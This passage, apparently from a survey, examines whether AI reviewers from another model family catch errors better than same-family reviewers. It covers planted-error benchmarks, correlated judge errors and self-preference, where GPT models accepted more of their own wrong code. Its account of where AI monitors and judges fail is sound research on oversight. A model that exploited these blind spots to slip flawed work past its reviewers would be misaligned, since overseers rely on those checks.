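Yang, Li and Li don't claim that the run shows any advantage over a same-family reviewer. They have proposed, but not run, a test that compares self-critique, two agents that share a model, and cross-family pairs in both directions. It would use at least 12 drafts and human raters who don't know which setup they are rating.

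### CrossAudit

*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, August 2026) describes a stricter scheme. An agent from one company does the research in small steps, and a model from another company audits each step against human-written rules. The auditor sees the files the agent submitted but not its prompts or reasoning. It can block a step only by citing a rule, but it can record other opinions without holding up the work. If the two models still disagree after three rounds, a person decides.

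Ordinary scripts check things such as units and missing data before the auditor runs. No model can overrule a failed check, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. Dong and Chen also saw a model fail at arithmetic better suited to a script. An auditor that had to show its unit conversions got one multiplication wrong by about twenty times the discrepancy it was judging.

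In one computational chemistry project, an OpenAI agent audits a Claude agent. Over 21 audits, the scripts and the auditor found 23 distinct problems. The Claude agent fixed 20 of them, and a later audit confirmed each fix. Without a same-family auditor on the same work, we can't tell how many of these problems one would also have found.

The assistant that drafted most of Dong and Chen's paper also screened the text and missed a reference error it had introduced days earlier. An external reviewer caught the error. But the screen was checking for signs of machine-written prose, not wrong references, so the miss is weak evidence of shared blind spots.

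They also ran a trial with planted errors. A script generated 30 research steps, 10 of them clean and 20 containing a total of 43 defects. Under lenient scoring, a GPT auditor found 41 defects and a Claude auditor found 38, a difference well within chance. However, the GPT auditor blocked all 30 steps, while the Claude auditor blocked none of the clean ones. Much of the disagreement came from a rule that every number needs a unit and a source, which only the GPT auditor enforced literally.

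The trial can't measure the benefit of a cross-family auditor because a script wrote the steps, so neither auditor shared a model family with the author. Neither ARIS nor CrossAudit has compared its reviewer with one from the author's model family.

### A controlled comparison

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) made that comparison using texts shorter and simpler than a research paper. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, for a total of 150.

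Song tested ten kinds of review, each with three runs over all 30 texts, for a total of 900 sessions. In four kinds, Claude reviewed its own work in the original conversation, in a second pass, as a sub-agent, or in a fresh session with only the text. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the text, with or without the request that had produced it. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

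The main measure was F1 for finding planted errors. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and a fresh Claude session scored 28.6%, but the difference was not significant. The two Gemini models scored between 24.0% and 29.0%. A single cross-family review was therefore not reliably better than a review by the writer's own model in a fresh session.

Two reviews by different models did find more than two by the writer's model. This table covers the reviews that saw only the text.

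| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One fresh Claude session | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One GPT-5.4 review | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two fresh Claude sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One of each | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews did (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 texts where neither GPT-5.4 review had failed. The two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors, and the mixed pair found 56.6%. Only this 4.1-point gap can be attributed to the difference between families, and it could easily be chance.

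All six cross-model conditions beat all four Claude conditions on tutorials, but a fresh Claude session did best on code. I'm cautious about the tutorial result because the matching program looked for Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The program may have missed correct findings in those reviews.

Using a reviewer from another model family can also introduce errors. Song classed 9.4% of the findings that matched no planted error as the reviewer's own misconceptions. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly claimed that a tool or feature from the writer's developer didn't exist.

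### Gaps in Song's records

Song audited the session records before the final analysis and found problems with the Claude baseline. Its 360 sessions came from earlier work, and Claude had copied its findings into structured files without keeping the raw output. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so Song dropped the run. The remaining Claude records are unverified.

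Song also dropped 14 cross-model sessions that had crashed or returned unreadable output. Counting them as reviews that found nothing lowers GPT-5.4's score from 32.3% to 30.9%, which makes its lead over a fresh Claude session even smaller. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory that was. None of its findings mention the answer file, but Song can't rule out that GPT-5.4 had access to it.

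The three fresh Claude runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The headline comparison uses one of the better combinations of runs, although mixing models gave a similar advantage in the weaker combinations.

A deeper limitation is that Claude planted the errors itself, so it must have been able to recognise them as errors, at least when it wrote them. The best reason to use a cross-family reviewer is that it might catch mistakes the writer's family can't recognise, and this design contains few of those. A test with the writer's natural mistakes could show a larger benefit.

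Song's check on older data found no clear benefit from adding a reviewer from another model family. It used public records of models looking for mistakes in real answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. The model that wrote the answers and Claude 3 Opus together caught 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than the writing model did in two passes, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they only had to say whether an answer contained a mistake.

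### Ten models reviewing one another's code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested reviewers on mistakes that coding agents had made naturally. Ten agents worked through sequences of requests on real software projects, and hidden tests identified their wrong solutions. The researchers paired 109 wrong solutions from each agent with correct solutions to the same requests by the same agent. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 solutions without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting each one.

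This table shows five of the ten reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 98.8% |

The sum would be 0% for a perfect reviewer and 100% for one that accepted code at random, whatever its acceptance rate. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the ten models, but its sum was much closer to 100% than to 0%. The models differed mainly in strictness. The Claude models, Kimi K3 and two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI accepted nearly everything, while the GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. The GPT auditor in the CrossAudit trial was also strict, blocking every clean step.

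The effect of a cross-family pairing therefore depends on how strict the reviewer is. By default, ARIS has a GPT reviewer check a Claude writer's work. That reviewer would stop more bad work than a Claude reviewer would, but it would also reject a great deal of good work. A Claude reviewer checking a GPT writer's work would probably let most mistakes through.

The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong solutions, compared with 37% to 52% of other agents' wrong solutions. They also rejected less of their own correct code (14% to 34%, compared with 45% to 61% of other agents' correct code), so they were no better at telling right from wrong when reviewing their own work. A likely reason is that a model interprets an ambiguous request the same way when it reviews the code as when it wrote it. Opus 5.5 showed a smaller version of the pattern,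 accepting 91% of its own wrong solutions and 75% of other agents'.

These figures measure self-preference, not family preference. Cuadron and Gupta compare a model's own code with everyone else's, including code from other GPT models. They describe the GPT reviewers as strict with every author but themselves, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra, for example, was not especially lenient with GPT-5.6. But the averages can't confirm this and could hide a family effect. The experiment gives clearer support for using a different model as the reviewer than for using a different model family.

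### Selecting the best of eight drafts

Scores can also be inflated without any favouritism when an agent writes several drafts and keeps the one its reviewer scores highest. Suppose there are eight drafts, and each score is the draft's quality plus the reviewer's error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of eight random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about

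1.42 × 1.41 ≈ 2.0

points above the average draft. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the winner's lead. The draft really is better by 1.0. The other 1.0 is luck, because the agent has picked a draft that this reviewer happened to overrate.

Now a second reviewer, which played no part in the choice, scores the winner. It sees the real gain of 1.0, plus whatever part of the first reviewer's error it shares:

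gain reported by the second reviewer = 1.0 + (correlation between the reviewers' errors) × 1.0

| Who scores the winning draft | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer that chose it | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A second reviewer, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| A second reviewer, independent errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This is the reason to use a held-out reviewer, as Nam and colleagues did when they evaluated ScientistTwo. The formula includes the correlation between errors but not the model family. A reviewer from another family that shares half of the first reviewer's errors will confirm half of the inflation, and its agreement will look like independent support.

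Switching to a cross-family reviewer improves the choice of draft only if that reviewer judges quality more accurately. If its errors are as large as a same-family reviewer's, the winning draft is still only 1.0 better than average. A constant family bonus cancels out here too. With a same-family reviewer that detected only half of each difference in quality, because it shared the writer's blind spots, the real gain would fall to about 0.64.

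Averaging two reviewers' scores before choosing helps, but again only to the extent that their errors differ. The real gain rises from 1.0 to about 1.16 if the errors are independent, and to about 1.08 if their correlation is 0.5.

### How much do errors differ between families?

In the example, two reviewers with completely independent errors would still have scores correlated at 0.5, because they both detect quality. We therefore can't infer how many mistakes the Agents4Science reviewers shared from the 0.48 correlation between their scores. Measuring shared errors requires a source of correct answers.

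In Song's test with 150 planted errors, one review each from Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors between them. They would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. By my calculation, their misses had a correlation of about 0.3, though some of this must come from errors that are hard for any reviewer to spot. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

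Studies with answer keys suggest that models from different families often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each developer to mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. The judges overrated models from their own developer the most, but they also overrated other developers' models. Song notes that when two models on one leaderboard in that study both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

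Model family may be only a rough guide to which models answer alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similarly pairs of models answered questions, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them (an average correlation of 0.84), whether or not they were from the same family. The relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. A developer choosing a reviewer would do better to measure how often it makes the same mistakes as the writer than to rely on its family.

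In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different developers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and more accurate judges did not reliably make more independent errors. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another when the analysis treated each judge's vote as separate evidence, but not when it allowed for shared errors. These judges compared answers by preference, so the result may not apply to reviewers looking for mistakes in a paper.

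Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether the overlap came from shared training, unclear marking rules or disagreements among the human raters.

### Overlap between reviews of scientific papers

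The closest evidence for research papers is in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' (2026) *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original submissions. They split the reviews into separate criticisms, and 45 scientists judged 2,960 of them.

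Two criticisms counted as overlapping if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. An objection to a figure's error bars and an objection to its colours would not overlap. GPT-5.4 classified the 65,704 pairs of criticisms, agreeing with human labels on 92.7% of a test set, and the researchers corrected the results for its error rate. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

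This exaggerates the contrast, because the percentages depend on how many criticisms each reviewer makes. The AI reviewers averaged about four and the human reviewers about nine. Two identical lists of four criticisms match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match in 11%. By another measure, a second human reviewer raised 26% of the first one's points. Overlap between AI reviewers can't exceed 100%, so by this measure it is at most about four times the human figure, rather than seven times.

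The AI reviewers still raised many of the same points. One of them raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, and all three together raised 46%. Three reviewers finding points independently at the same rate would have raised about 61%. Again, part of the gap may come from points that only a specialist would raise.

The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, so many of the criticisms the models share are presumably sound. But the overlap matters when a pipeline relies on a third model family to catch what two others missed. A human reviewer adds more variety, since AI and human criticisms overlapped in only about 5% of pairs.

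A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment avoids shared errors. In the coding experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, agents completed 51% of their 20-request projects when nobody checked their work. When they were told only that the hidden tests had failed and had one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%.

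## Judging against planted errors

Song tested reviewers by planting errors in short texts such as code and tutorials. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in scientific papers to compare automated reviewers. They also tested whether the judges that marked the reviews favoured their own model families.

### 357 errors in 30 papers

The test set consisted of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models involved. A language model planted four types of error: false claims about cited papers, numerical inconsistencies, mathematical mistakes, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. One subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract, and a blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. Each paper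 had three copies with up to four errors each, plus a clean copy to test for false alarms.

Twelve systems reviewed the papers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were each tested with a one-sentence prompt and a long structured prompt. The other four were three public reviewers and the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines models from all three developers. This table shows the share of planted errors that each of eight systems found.

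| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

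With the short prompt, the choice of model changed the detection rate by about 50 points. A developer choosing a reviewer to catch errors should therefore care more about the model's ability than about whether it shares a family with the writer.

The results also allow a rough check for shared blind spots, because a Claude model planted the astrophysics errors and a Gemini model planted the machine learning ones. If models tend to miss errors written by their own family, Claude should do relatively badly in astrophysics and Gemini in machine learning. With the long prompt, Claude's rate was 18.9 points higher in machine learning than in astrophysics, and Gemini's was 13.8 points higher. The 5-point difference is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is more than ±10 points.

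### Judges of reviews, not of papers

Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each review had found each planted error. Each judge read the review together with the record of planted errors and voted on each error, and the majority vote decided the result.

The panel judged reviews, so family preference here would mean, for example, that the GPT judge gave a GPT review credit for an error the review had only vaguely described. The benchmark can't show whether a reviewer is easier on papers written by its own model family, because it doesn't compare papers by different families.

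When the panel was unsure or split, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often decided alone, with access to the full paper. This happened for 35% of the errors and reversed the panel's verdict in 2.7% of all cases. The test for family preference uses only the first round of votes, so it doesn't cover these decisions.

### The test for family preference

Eight of the twelve reviewers rely on models from a single family. For each one, Zubeldia and colleagues calculated

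difference = detection rate according to the same-family judge − average detection rate according to the other two judges

All three judges vote on the same error in the same review, so comparing their votes removes the effect of review quality, as it did in the four-family panel of Awuni and colleagues. Differences in leniency remain, and the GPT judge voted "detected" more often than the others regardless of the reviewer. The researchers therefore calculated an adjusted version that compares each judge with its own average over all reviews. In machine learning, the GPT judge credited the short-prompt GPT-5.5 reviewer with 1.9 points more than the other judges did, but 0.7 points less after the adjustment.

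| Average over eight reviewers, in percentage points | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | −1.37 | −0.17 |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.41 to −0.39 | −0.97 to 0.66 |
| Adjusted difference | −1.31 | −0.05 |

Family preference would make these figures positive, but none of them is, and the confidence intervals rule out an average preference of even one point. The same kind of comparison showed a 6.7-point lift in the four-family panel, where the judges chose between answers without an answer key. Zubeldia and colleagues don't interpret the negative astrophysics figure as a bias against a judge's own family, since a difference of about one point could come from how thoroughly each judge reads.

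They also examined the cases where the panel split two to one. If all three judges were equally likely to dissent, the same-family judge would be the dissenter a third of the time. A biased judge would often be the only one to vote "detected" for its family's review, and seldom the only one to vote "missed".

| How often the same-family judge dissented alone | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
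| Two judges voted "detected" | 38.1% of 42 | 21.1% of 38 |
| Two judges voted "missed" | 16.9% of 65 | 24.3% of 70 |

Only the 21.1% in machine learning fits family preference, and its confidence interval reaches 33.3%.

The second test is not independent evidence, though. When all three judges agree, the difference is zero, so the averages in the first test come entirely from the split votes. In astrophysics, the same-family judge was alone in voting "detected" 11 times and alone in voting "missed" 16 times. It sided with one other judge for "detected" 26 times and for "missed" 54 times, and each of these counts half as much. The sum over all 1,396 votes is

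(11 + 26/2 − 16 − 54/2) / 1,396 = −1.4 points

which matches the published average. The same calculation gives −0.17 in machine learning.

The count also left little room for bias. Even if the same-family judge had been alone in voting "detected" in all 107 split cases, the astrophysics difference would have been only 7.7 points.

### With and without an answer key

The judges agreed closely because they had an answer key, with correlations between their votes ranging from 0.90 to 0.93. For the clean copies, Zubeldia and colleagues used a similar panel from the same three model families to decide whether a reviewer's general criticisms of a paper were real problems or false alarms. These judges had the paper but no key, and the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Part of the drop may be a statistical artefact, because the panel classed only about 3% of such criticisms by the leading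 reviewers as false, and correlations tend to be low when nearly every verdict is the same.

The contrast suggests that family preference has less influence when a question has a checkable answer. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test this, because they ran their family test only on the panel with the answer key. The same formula would work on the other panel, since many of the criticisms came from single-family reviewers and the verdicts are published.

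An experiment on exam marking supports the first half of the idea, that removing an answer key weakens agreement between markers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT and Claude models answered questions from Taiwanese national exams and marked one another's answers. On twelve of the questions, removing the detailed criteria from the marking guide but keeping the official answer left reliability unchanged, at 0.88 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means that the markers are interchangeable. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability to 0.63 and raised scores by 7% of full marks.

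Lin found no sign of family preference with the full guide, where his averages give a same-family lift of about −0.005 of full marks. He reports no such test without the official answer, so his experiment leaves the same gap. It also has only one main model from each family.

But a checkable answer alone doesn't prevent self-preference. In the coding tests of Pombal and colleagues, most judges favoured their own family's work, perhaps because the answers were available only to a program. Roytburg and colleagues found that self-preference nearly vanished on maths problems but remained strong on factual multiple-choice questions. Self-preference seems to depend on whether the judge has the answer or can easily work it out. This fits Lin's results, in which markers without the key could still tell good answers from bad ones on a maths question they could solve themselves.

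Pombal and colleagues also found that bias fell when they dropped requirements that judges often disagreed on. On coding, where a self-preference ratio of 1 means no bias, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. An automated reviewer scoring a new paper has no answer key, so it is more like these judges than like the panel that checked reviews for planted errors.

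### What the design cannot detect

The family test compares judges with one another, so it can't detect a preference that all three share, such as a liking for reviews written in a confident style.

A small human check suggests that the panel may be slightly generous. One of the researchers marked the reviews of one astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rate for that paper was 34.8% according to the panel and 31.1% according to the researcher. With only one annotator, it is unclear whether the panel or the researcher was right.

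Without a key, a panel from three families may carry little more weight than one judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. The usual formula for the number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent gives

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

so the second and third judges together added less than half a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent ones.

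Reviewers from every model family may also miss some planted errors, and a cross-family reviewer is little help with those. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it had reported all its measures, and no reviewer asked about it.

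A planted error also may not be a real one. Zubeldia and colleagues checked automatically that each edit changed the text and that the paper still compiled, but these checks don't establish that the edit introduced an error. In *FLAWS* (2025), an earlier benchmark, human annotators judged 90% of the errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% of those planted by GPT-5 to be valid.

The benchmark also leaves out novelty and importance, which have no clear right answer. A reviewer could most easily favour its own family's ideas when judging these qualities. The benchmark doesn't measure scores either, so it wouldn't detect a reviewer that lists every planted error and still recommends acceptance.

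### Calculations, algebra and cited papers

Some checks produce evidence that doesn't depend on a model's taste. To check numbers, Skepthical has two models from different families list numerical statements and keeps those they agree on. A third model rereads each passage to confirm the number, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. One model translates each equation into code, a model from another family checks the translation, and algebra software tests whether the two sides are equal. For citations, Skepthical downloads the cited paper, and a model decides from that paper alone whether it supports the claim.

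Retrieval helped most in astrophysics, where Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning it found 53.3%, compared with 60.0% for Claude Code, which could have downloaded the papers. The models' training seems to cover the machine learning literature well enough for them to spot many false citations without retrieval.

Access to tools helped only when the model used them. In the astrophysics runs, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper. With the short prompt it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than a single call to the same model (28.8% against 36.7%). With the long prompt it wrote scripts and beat the single call by 12 percentage points on numerical errors and 16 on mathematical ones, but the gains in machine learning were not significant.

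Skepthical's algebra checks contributed less than its design suggests. In astrophysics, its mathematics module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors the system found, and models that simply read the paper found most of the rest. The numerical module did better, identifying 27 of 36. It mostly missed errors in statements the models had never selected for checking.

Overall, Skepthical did not detect significantly more errors than GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt. Its clearer advantage was in false alarms, which made up 3% to 4% of its criticisms of clean papers, compared with 17% to 21% of GPT-5.5's. However, this comparison may favor Skepthical, because Zubeldia and colleagues used its own mathematics module to decide which mathematical criticisms were false.

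Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, also ran the code that accompanied papers. They counted a result as evidence only if the run used the same data, metric and model as the claim. For a paper on generating 3D cities from text, their system found a problem that a reader of the paper alone could not have discovered. When it ran the code with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the city, which casts doubt on the claim that the text controls the result.

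But code often fails to run. Among 28 papers with code, the system completed at least one experiment for 14 and obtained valid evidence about a claim for only 8. When Yue and colleagues switched off execution on those 28 papers, the share of flawed or doubtful claims that the system accepted rose only from 6.5% to 8.0%. Checking claims against the literature mattered more. Without it, the share of known problems that the system found across all 300 papers fell by 14.6 percentage points.

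How a system turns evidence into a verdict also affects how often it accepts flawed claims. FactReview's final step is a program that applies fixed rules to the evidence. When a language model applied the same written rules to the same evidence instead, the share of flawed or doubtful claims accepted rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) translated the main theorems of seven research papers into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, and exposed a gap in one published proof. But Lean can't verify that the translated theorem matches the one in the paper. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts compared 494 translated items with the original papers and found 473 faithful, so code that Lean accepts can still misstate a paper. A model usually does the first comparison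 of a translation with its original, and it could overlook a mistranslation by another model from its family.
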